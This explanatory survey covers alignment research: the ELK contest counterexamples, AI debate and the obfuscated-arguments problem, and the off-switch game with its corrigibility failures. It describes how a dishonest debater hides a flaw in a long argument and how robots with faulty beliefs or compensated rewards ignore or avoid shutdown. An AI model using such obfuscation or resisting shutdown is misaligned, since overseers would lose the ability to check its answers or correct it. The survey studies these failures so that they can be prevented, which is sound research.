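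A commenter on the results doubted that obfuscation could ever be efficient enough, citing a 2017 implementation that took 23.5 minutes to obfuscate a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true, and produced a program of 11.6 gigabytes. The reply was that obfuscation should multiply the computation required by a fixed factor, which cannot close a gap that the breaker can make as large as they like. This is a good answer under the worst-case standard, but it gives much less reason to expect an obfuscated simulator in a particular network, where the gap has a definite size and the fixed factor might exceed it. The commenter conceded the counterexample but still expected the trainer to win in practice.

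### Proposals that cost the breaker more

The Alignment Research Center listed Marks as the only winner for a proposal based on continuity. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond in its place. Raising the screen takes a second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The events in the vault are almost the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, and so are the direct translator's answers, but the human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth. A trainer could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state barely changes.

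The breaker has to suppose that small changes in the predictor's state can represent large changes in the world. If the predictor stores what it knows as sentences, for example, inserting "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a sentence's meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then jump constantly, and the penalty could favour the human simulator. The builder might respond by training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but the world itself has sharp breaks, as when a slight change in a ball's momentum puts it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoids the problem, but it did not claim to have shown that none exists.

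Three entries in ARC's list of winners proposed training a sequence of reporters, one for each of a series of gradually stronger predictors. Honest translation may be the simplest way to report on a very weak predictor, so the first reporter could start out honest. The trainer then penalises the complexity of the change from each reporter to the next, instead of the complexity of the reporter itself. A change from honesty to simulation always has at least some fixed complexity. If the predictors are close enough together, the update that keeps the reporter honest should be simpler at every step. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small updates.

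To break this, ARC supposed that the predictor begins to mix in a second way of predicting the world:

prediction = (1 − w) × old method + w × new method

The weight w can rise smoothly from zero, so the predictor never changes abruptly. But as soon as w is above zero, an honest reporter needs a complete translator for the new method, even if that method barely affects the prediction. If the translator is more complex than a human simulator, training adds the simulator instead. The reporter is then honest about whatever the predictor works out in the old way and imitates human answers about the rest. This counterexample describes a specific event that could undo early honesty, so it would worry someone relying on gradual training even if they rejected the worst-case standard.

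The breaker had the most trouble with proposals that used compression. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant who asked to be named only as "P", won prizes for versions of this idea. A compressor shrinks the predictor's state, keeping what is needed to answer a set of questions and discarding what would let anyone reconstruct the footage. The reporter receives only the compressed version. A human simulator needs the footage, so it should be unable to answer the questions.

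In the counterexample, the compressor itself works out what people would believe on seeing the footage, and stores only a compact code for a world that fits those beliefs. The reporter then reads its answers from that code, including the human errors. ARC admitted that it was not clear whether any compressor could do this with a feasible amount of computation, since the most obvious method has to go through every possible world. It expected that in practice the best compressor would translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others. The strategy therefore counts as broken because of a cheating method that may be impossible to run. ARC used the word "counterexample" for both this case and the randomising reporter, so a funder looking for the entries most worth developing would learn more from ARC's doubt about feasibility than from that word.

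### Judgement and convergence

The Alignment Research Center said it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" in judging the entries, no doubt with plenty of mistakes, and had no time to correct them. It also warned that failing to win a prize did not consistently mean a proposal had little value. For entries that penalised a reporter for reading too much of the predictor, the judges mostly avoided deciding whether the counterexample counted as new, because most of those entries had other elements that needed a more complex reply.

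The bigger surprise was how much the proposals converged, which ARC said it had underestimated. Several contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Its list of winners by strategy has 29 entries, 16 of them under the heading of making the reporter useful to another AI.

When many people arrive at similar ideas, it is hard to say who deserves the money. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple said he would have been about half as likely to come up with his winning idea without reading an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He therefore suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of his prize, and he believed that it had. On a $5,000 prize, that is $1,250.

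Dalrymple based the fraction on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add across every order in which the contributors could have arrived. Dalrymple estimated that he would have had a 50% chance of having the idea alone, and the calculation assumes that Viteri's comment alone would have won nothing. If Viteri comes first, he adds nothing. If he comes second, he raises the expected reward from half the prize to all of it. His average contribution is therefore a quarter of the prize. Only Dalrymple was in a position to estimate his own chance of having the idea, and the arrangement worked because he volunteered it. Viteri also won $10,000 for a proposal of his own in the first round.

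### What the rule left unpaid

ARC deliberately spent most of the $250,000 on strategies that it believed would fail in the worst case, and it had a counterexample to every family of winning proposals that it described. An entry won money by making the breaker's job harder, and people could learn something about what a solution must handle from the new assumption that defeated it. The rule also made decisions easier to explain, because the judges could reject an entry by pointing to a counterexample on the list, and had to identify an assumption missing from the list before awarding a prize.

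The base prize did not depend on how plausible the new assumption was. An entry that failed only in a very strange world qualified for the same $5,000 as one that failed in a fairly ordinary world nobody had yet described. The judges could pay more for entries they found promising, but doing so required the kind of judgement the rule was designed to avoid.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered no separate prize for counterexamples. Entrants had to submit a training strategy, and a new counterexample could increase the prize for it. They could describe a broad, vague idea for solving ELK and then present a new counterexample that ruled out the whole category, so someone whose real contribution was the counterexample could still enter. ARC might have used its discretion to pay for a counterexample sent in alone, such as a stronger attack on the consistency check, but it hadn't promised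 to.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found most of the counterexamples itself. Entrants submitted their proposals privately, and ARC did not publish them all, though it encouraged people to post their own, so an outsider would have had trouble finding the winning entries to attack. In its results, ARC credits winners by strategy but names no one for the counterexamples, even though it says that some submissions contained ones it had not seen before. Christiano and colleagues would have counted a fundamental counterexample as major progress, but under the rules in January 2022, someone who found one was eligible for money only if they also invented a proposal to go with it.

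## Debate and the problem of arguments too long to check

Most counterexamples to ELK strategies were thought experiments, but the counterexample that has shaped research on AI debate since 2020 came from watching people argue about physics problems. The researchers who found it wanted debate to work, and one of them, Paul Christiano, had helped propose the method.

### Two debaters and a judge

When a question is too hard for people to judge an AI's answer directly, they cannot train the AI by rewarding correct answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue about the answer instead. The systems take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing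 a lie, so that both systems would learn to be honest.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a large change to a piece of software. One debater writes the change, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second replies that one step relies on a library whose installed version does not match its documentation. A human can look up the version number without reading the rest of the code.

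A short debate can settle a very long argument because each round narrows the dispute. If every round halves the number of steps in question, an argument of a million steps comes down to a single step after 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues proved a version of this in a mathematical model, where a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. The proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the step where an opponent had gone wrong.

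### People arguing about physics

*AI safety via debate* had little evidence from practice, only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits, and Irving and his co-authors wanted to test debates between real people as soon as possible. Barnes and Christiano reported on such a test in *Debate update* (2020), in which people argued for the right or the wrong answer to physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the problems were still hard for them.

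Dishonest debaters had several ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop each one:

| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| A debater avoids precise answers and steers away from weak points | Debaters state explicit claims and objections, and each round follows one of them |
| Every claim is correct, but together they mislead | Debaters can also argue about which answer the round's claims support |
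| A debater says something vague and picks its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs part of a debater's score |
| Claiming 99.99% certainty usually beats an honest 98% | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so in the human version a teammate answered the questions about the vague statement, having seen the debate only up to that point.

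One tactic still worked after all these changes. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error, with no clue to where it was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no fix for it.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, of which 999 are correct. Both debaters know the answer is false, so they know the argument has a flaw, but neither knows where it is. If the honest debater knew, they could lead the judge to it in about ten rounds by halving the argument each time. Otherwise they can only guess, and a judge who checks one random step finds the flaw 0.1% of the time. The judge would need to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding it.

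The judge can't guard against flawed arguments by distrusting all long ones, because honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. Suppose an honest debater gives an argument with 1,000 correct steps, and the opponent insists that it contains a mistake but can't say where. In another debate, a dishonest debater gives an argument with one wrong step out of 1,000, and the opponent suspects a mistake but can't find it. If the judge checks one step at random, it will be correct every time in the first debate and 999 times out of 1,000 in the second.

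A debater can write an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Barnes and Christiano show how with formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. If A is false, the first is false. Someone who is unsure about A cannot tell which assertion to attack. The debater then defends both assertions in the same way, using new statements, which produces four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and still only one is false.

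The debater looks for a subclaim that an honest person might make, that would support the answer, and that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. After repeating this enough times, the debater has either found a true claim or collected enough false ones to defend almost anything.

A simpler illustration uses a very large number. A quick test can show that the number has factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater picks some X and claims that the number has no factors below X and none above it. An honest debater who could reliably say which claim is wrong could factor the number, and encryption systems depend on that being hard. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge that testing for factors is much easier than finding them.

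The physics arguments worried them more. They wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison, and each already had around 30 steps when it was less than half complete. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. Part of the difficulty is that an expert may know an answer by intuition, built up over many similar problems. To convince a layperson, the expert has to replace that intuition with a long chain of small steps, and the intuition may not help the expert find a flaw in somebody else's chain.

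### What the counterexample defeated

Before the experiments, Barnes and Christiano hoped that debate could verify any answer supported by an argument if a person could understand each step, even if the whole argument was too long for anyone to read. They had extended the 2018 theorem to a larger class of problems, NEXP, which includes problems with exponentially long proofs. The counterexample shows that debate cannot verify every such answer when the debaters have limited computing power.

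They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would find a flaw. The argument could be short enough for this to work, or it could be robust, meaning that its conclusion is false only if many steps are wrong. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, 20 random checks would find a bad one about 88% of the time. In complexity terms, this restriction reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE or NEXP to a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, MA covers problems for which a debater can write out a complete argument and a judge can check it using some random choices.

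The 2018 theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the flaw. Debate can still help with arguments too long for an unaided person to check but short compared with the computation used in training. The experiments leave room for doubt about how common the problem is. A commenter asked whether other physics experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts, and learned that nobody had tested this systematically.

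Barnes and Christiano also limited their claim to originality. Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the 2018 proposal, had raised the general worry with others several years earlier that debate might fail because perfect play could take too much computation. The new finding was that people could create such cases deliberately, in ordinary language, for all the physics questions they had been studying. This would have been hard to learn from outside the project. The tactic was less obviously useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater had many easier tricks, so its importance became clear only after supporters of debate had blocked those tricks.

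The counterexample led to two lines of research. Barnes and Christiano looked for ways to trust what a model learns from data without checking every answer by debate. This led them to imitative generalization, one of the strategies to which the ELK report later gave a counterexample. Irving and others tried to repair debate. In 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, listed a "solution to obfuscated arguments" among three things that debate needs to reward the right behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute based a research agenda on the gaps the paper identified, and later invited outside researchers to apply for grants.

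### Writing out the whole argument

A reader commenting on the 2020 post had already suggested a repair, in which both debaters write out their full arguments in advance so that each can search the other's for a mistake. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate might run in practice, but only if the argument is short enough to write down.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turned this kind of approach into a theory. One debater commits to a complete line of reasoning, each step of which a careful person could check. The other checks the reasoning and points to a step it says is wrong, and the human judges only that step. With the 1,000-step argument, the honest critic checks every step, finds the bad one and shows it to the judge. The paper gives the example of an AI that drafts a legal contract, where people would need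 to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract was.

Their first theorem covers any question that a computation of T steps can answer using S units of memory, where some of the steps may ask for a human judgment. It guarantees a debate with these costs:

- each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T
- the judge needs time proportional to S log T
- the number of human judgments stays fixed, however large T is

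The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved similar results for human judges who sometimes answer the same question differently. They checked the main theorem for such judges with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The added assumption is that the AI can produce the whole argument in a form that people could check. This is a large concession, because a model might reach a correct answer quickly with concepts that people lack, while a version that people could check is too long even for the model to write. The repair therefore gives a rigorous and efficient way to use debate on the problems that the counterexample had not ruled out, but it does not extend debate to the longer arguments that made it attractive in 2018.

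### Letting the second debater be unsure

To judge arguments that nobody can write out in full, a debate has to explore only a small part of them, and this is where a hidden flaw becomes a problem. The 2025 repair, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires the second debater to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
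3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judges whatever claim is left.

Alice earns a reward if Bob is wrong in the direction she named, and loses one if he is wrong in the other. The middle rounds compare Bob's new estimates with his earlier ones, and the last round compares his estimate with the human's judgment. The rewards grow from round to round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob's error late still ends with a net gain.

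Bob can respond to the 1,000-step argument by saying that exactly one step is false and that it could be any of them. He gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true but still maintains that the conclusion is false. Alice has to name a step where he is mistaken, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. She will almost certainly choose a true step, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, and earn almost nothing.

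This is a simplification, because Bob's work in the proof grows at least in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. A real debate would have to spread the 1,000 steps over several rounds with a few subclaims in each.

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts. Let d be the number of times the debate narrows to a subclaim, and let ρ measure how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors. Then:

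honest Alice's expected payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), on almost all questions

any Alice's average payoff ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The second line holds if Bob plays well, and he can make η as small as he likes by computing more. An honest Alice can expect at least a certain minimum payoff on almost every question. If η is negligible, an Alice who is right 60% of the time earns on average at most 60% of that minimum. Training that rewards Alice for her payoff should therefore push her towards correct answers.

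For the first line to hold, Alice has to know the answers to her own subclaims, and her argument has to be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4.

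A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right is far less stable. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the errors can be spread so that one step is always wrong, which gives a ρ of 1,000. Bob could then deny a true conclusion by taking 0.1 percentage points off the probability of each step, and Alice would gain very little by exposing him. The protocol rejects arguments like this whether or not they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since a liar still cannot gain from an unstable argument.

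### Objections to the 2025 repair

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum, and Beth Barnes replied in the comments. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since a judge who ignores every suspicious argument is already safe from lies. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post, and she pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be right.

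Irving agreed with Barnes. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with him, thought many people who knew about the problem would learn something from the result, because they had not realised that safety was possible despite it. Barnes also found the paper's title misleading and expected it to change. The July 2026 revision keeps "Avoiding Obfuscation" in the title, but its abstract uses the weaker word "mitigate".

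Other objections concerned the assumptions about the debaters and the judge. One commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theory treats them as similar systems with access to the same knowledge, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against. Another asked about judges who are consistently biased, for example toward believing cheerful claims. Irving called this a big issue. His example was that people may use these methods to check AI-written safety research, and they love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

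It is also unclear how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that they exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but a judge may be unable to tell whether the evidence is independent. Ten studies that share a faulty data set offer little more protection than one. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note, later quantified this problem.

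The theorem also does not guarantee that ordinary training would find a good Bob. Its proof describes a procedure that would construct a good Bob of modest size, which shows that one exists. But nobody can run the procedure, because it needs the true answers at every step.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained both roles on questions about long reading passages. They report that the debates failed to produce truthful reasoning, and that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, not merely a lack of scale. The evidence for this is weak, because both debaters started from a one-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, and the estimator sometimes failed even to output a valid probability in the comparison runs without training.

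### A proof of what debate cannot do

Larger studies of debate in 2026 had more encouraging results, but they mostly tested something other than obfuscated arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate makes models less likely to exploit the flaws of an AI judge. It leaves for future work the "fuzzy" tasks that have no automatic check, where people would need debate most. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges improved, especially those who started with low confidence. Neither result settles whether a skilled liar could use an obfuscated argument, and Irving complained in 2025 that most experiments since the original one were too weak to detect the problem.

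The theory advanced further, partly because the 2025 proof contained a mistake. The first definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others, when it should have used the probability of each subclaim on its own. The two can be very different when an argument has a single hidden flaw. If exactly one of 1,000 steps is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then each step is 99.9% likely to be true. But if the first 999 are true, the last is certainly false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the revised paper lists them alongside the original three authors.

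Three of those six authors would have been enough to correct the proof, but the newcomers also built a better protocol with Brown-Cohen. In the version from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then dispute one of these, or he can make her lose by showing that her conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims.

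Suppose Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her. If the true share is no more than half, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be wrong or misdescribed, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error could overturn her majority, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to single errors.

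Bob can use the same calculation that measures an argument's sensitivity to decide how often to pick each subclaim. After d rounds he has a chance of at least 1/ρ^d of exposing a lie, and he can raise that chance as high as he likes by repeating the debate. With 99 subclaims in each of three rounds, a complete search would cover nearly a million claims. If ρ is 4, Bob instead needs about 64 debates, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the question.

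This protocol handles the same class of problems as the 2025 one but gives stronger guarantees. The earlier theorem showed only that honesty is advantageous on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depended on Alice's. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. This is important under a worst-case standard because a system that is honest on average could still lie about the few questions that matter most.

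Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it uses people's judgments but no information about how they reach them. If every way of breaking down a question has a sensitivity of at least ρ in each round, finding a flawed claim takes on the order of ρ^d queries. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, this means around 1,000 queries, about the same as checking steps at random. Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, after failing to find anything better, that random checking might be the limit, and the proof confirms this for black-box protocols.

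Other researchers had already begun to look beyond debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single AI that has to prove its answer, and cites obfuscated arguments among the limitations of using two AIs. Every theoretical debate protocol so far has treated human judgment as a black box, and the lower bound shows researchers who stay with debate that this is the assumption to attack. In 2025, Barnes had suggested another possible approach. When debaters check a proof that a number has factors, their mathematical knowledge lets them tell quickly whether each lemma is correct, but it doesn't help them find the factors. Nobody has yet designed a protocol that can detect this difference, but one that did could accept some long and delicate arguments that current protocols have to reject.

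## The off-switch game and what happens when its assumptions fail

The counterexample to debate challenged the 2018 theorem's assumption of unlimited computing power but left the theorem itself intact. The same kind of objection has been raised against a theorem about whether an AI would let people turn it off. The proof of that theorem is short enough that readers can see exactly what effect denying an assumption has.

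An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. A capable system needs a reason to cooperate, since it may be able to disable the switch or mislead the person holding it, but giving it one is difficult.

### Why an unsure robot waits

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found such a reason in the robot's own uncertainty. Their robot wants whatever is best for a human and is considering an action worth U to her. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities. It can do one of three things:

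- act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait while she either allows it or presses the switch

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so waiting is worth whichever is larger, U or 0. Writing E for the average over the robot's beliefs, the central result is:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

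The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average cannot be less than the average of U or less than 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains because it learns something about U from her decision. It would learn nothing about U from a lightning strike that cut the power at random, so it would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

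Waiting can be worthwhile for the robot even if the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. In this example, the robot would choose to wait as long as her error rate was below about 43%.

A robot that is certain of U may act without waiting for the human. If it is sure that U is +10, waiting for a human who wrongly switches it off 10% of the time is worth only 9, so it acts. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors thought this was sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

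They also worked out the trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and c is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if her interventions were random. As σ² approaches zero, the robot's reason to wait disappears.

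A designer can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers concluded that an "appropriate level of uncertainty" about objectives leads to safer designs.

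### A robot with a sign error

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows, and learns about it from her behaviour. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens when a programming mistake makes the robot's uncertainty inappropriate.

With the same numbers, suppose the action is really worth −20, but the robot is certain it is worth either +5 or +10, with equal probability.

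| What the robot believes about U | Act | Switch off | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for one who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (60%) or −20 (40%) | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| +5 (50%) or +10 (50%) | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 6.75 |

The second robot gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human, because it expects her to allow the action every time. If she sometimes errs, it prefers to act without waiting. Pressing the switch wouldn't convince it that the action is bad, because it has ruled out every negative value of U and can only interpret the press as a mistake. It is still unsure how large U is, but it is certain that U is positive, and her decision could only tell it whether U is positive.

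Carey's own scenario shows how a robot could come to hold such beliefs. A robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows the value of θ, but the robot considers both values equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has entered a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The faulty robot calculates 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, and does not consider that its formula might be wrong.

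Both of those numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky path whatever the human orders and whatever it learns about θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and each of these loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases gain at most 2 each, which adds at most 1.9 to the average, so no strategy available to the human can make it positive.

Carey then adds a shutdown button partway along the risky path. The human orders a shutdown, but the faulty robot calculates a value of 0 for stopping and at least 2 for continuing, so it continues and the average stays negative.

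A cruder button, which the programmers hard-code the robot to obey, works better. The human can order the safe path and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A working robot scores 1 and a faulty one scores 0, for an average of 0.9. This advantage lasts only as long as the robot cannot avoid the button. A faulty robot that can avoid it will do so, because its model of people includes mistaken shutdown orders.

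### Paying the robot not to care

One response is to reward the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working robot will try to get itself shut down, and the human gets nothing useful from it. A more carefully chosen reward would leave the robot indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced this idea with a scenario in which a guard is ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that cares about surviving would try to take control of the explosives or the guard, but an indifferent one would have no reason to.

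Carey tried a simple version that gives the robot, once it reaches the button, the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward. If avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for example because the robot can reuse the button's hardware, the robot avoids the button and the loss of 50 recurs. Making the robot exactly indifferent does not solve the problem, because its choice is then undefined. Breaking ties in the human's favour would make it defer at every button, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

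A more elaborate version had already failed in *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), one of whom was Armstrong. They gave the robot a score that depends on whether someone presses the button:

score if nobody presses = N

score if someone presses = S + E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]

N measures success at the robot's normal task, and S rewards it for shutting down properly. The two added terms make the average score the same whether or not someone presses the button. A robot with this score shuts down when someone does, and it will not give up anything merely to change the chance of a press. But the score leads it to plan as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two problems.

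One concerns the machines the robot builds. Suppose it writes the control software for heavy construction machinery and could make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. Leaving this feature out lowers S, but the payment rises to compensate. The robot therefore won't include the feature if doing so delays its normal task at all.

The other problem is that the robot can gain by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it averages 5 if it only watches the toss. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average score given no press is 10, and the robot receives that same average when the arm presses the button. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. A robot that could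 not reach its own button might do something destructive after bad news to get people to press it.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem seemed harder because the compensation itself causes it. They noted that Armstrong's own version avoids this problem but still makes an agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

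These failures differ from Carey's because the robot in *Corrigibility* calculates its score correctly, and the score is exactly the one its designers intended. Nobody can answer the coin example by saying that it breaks an assumption. The off-switch game was partly an attempt to improve on indifference by giving the robot a positive reason to keep its switch.

### Is misspecification a separate problem?

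Supporters of the game can reply that every method fails if someone programs it wrongly, and that they had already recognised the problem. The original paper listed misspecification, a mismatch between the robot's model and the truth, as future work. Three of its four authors then studied the problem with Smitha Milli, several months before Carey's paper appeared.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to infer what a person wants. If people sometimes give bad orders and the second robot's model of their preferences is right, that robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. The paper also says that a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong, and it simulates what happens then. A robot whose model lacked something people cared about obeyed too little,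 and could do worse than one that followed every order. When the model instead included features people didn't care about, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did well.

In one example of the harmful case, a self-driving car models its passenger's preferences about speed and fuel but not about travel sickness. To avoid feeling sick, the passenger orders a route that has fewer bends but is slower and uses more fuel. No combination of preferences about speed and fuel makes that order sensible, so the car overrules it.

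Their fix is a trial period. The robot obeys every order for a while (ten orders in the simulation) and checks how often it would have chosen the same action itself after seeing only that order. If its model is right and it uses a particular method of estimating preferences, it should almost always agree with the order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying after the trial. In the simulation, this helped the robots whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run.

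The trial would probably reveal Carey's sign error if the choice came up repeatedly. When θ is 1, the human keeps ordering the safe path, while the faulty robot would always have chosen the risky one. But in Carey's scenario the robot makes that choice only once, so there is no trial period. The repair therefore answers part of the objection, and Carey agreed that it would stop some bad plans.

He then gave a case that the trial misses. Suppose the robot's model treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, and the robot records that she chose "the action", as it predicted, so it passes the trial with a perfect score. When it starts acting for itself, it always carries out the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders indefinitely. The trial compares the human's orders with the robot's predictions,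 so it can't detect an error that distorts both in the same way.

Robots that learn from people over time are also a problem for the off-switch game. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. The institute argued that a robot that learns what people want by observing them will eventually have nothing more to learn from a veto, and will stop deferring. This is harmless if the robot has learned correctly, but if its way of learning was wrong, it ends up as confident as Carey's robot, even without a sign error.

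### When denying an assumption is fair

Carey uses the scenario to challenge the broader suggestion that uncertainty about objectives gives robots a reason to accept correction. It is not a counterexample to the theorem, which assumes the robot's beliefs about U are sound. Anyone can make a theorem's conclusion fail by dropping one of its conditions, so the objection needs some further justification.

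Carey's best argument is based on what an off switch is for. People want one for when other safeguards have failed, including the robot's understanding of what they want. A theorem that assumes this understanding is correct leaves out many of the cases in which they would use the switch. Soares and colleagues made a similar point before the game existed. They imagined programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying they are unhappy. The AI may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and will study the question, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

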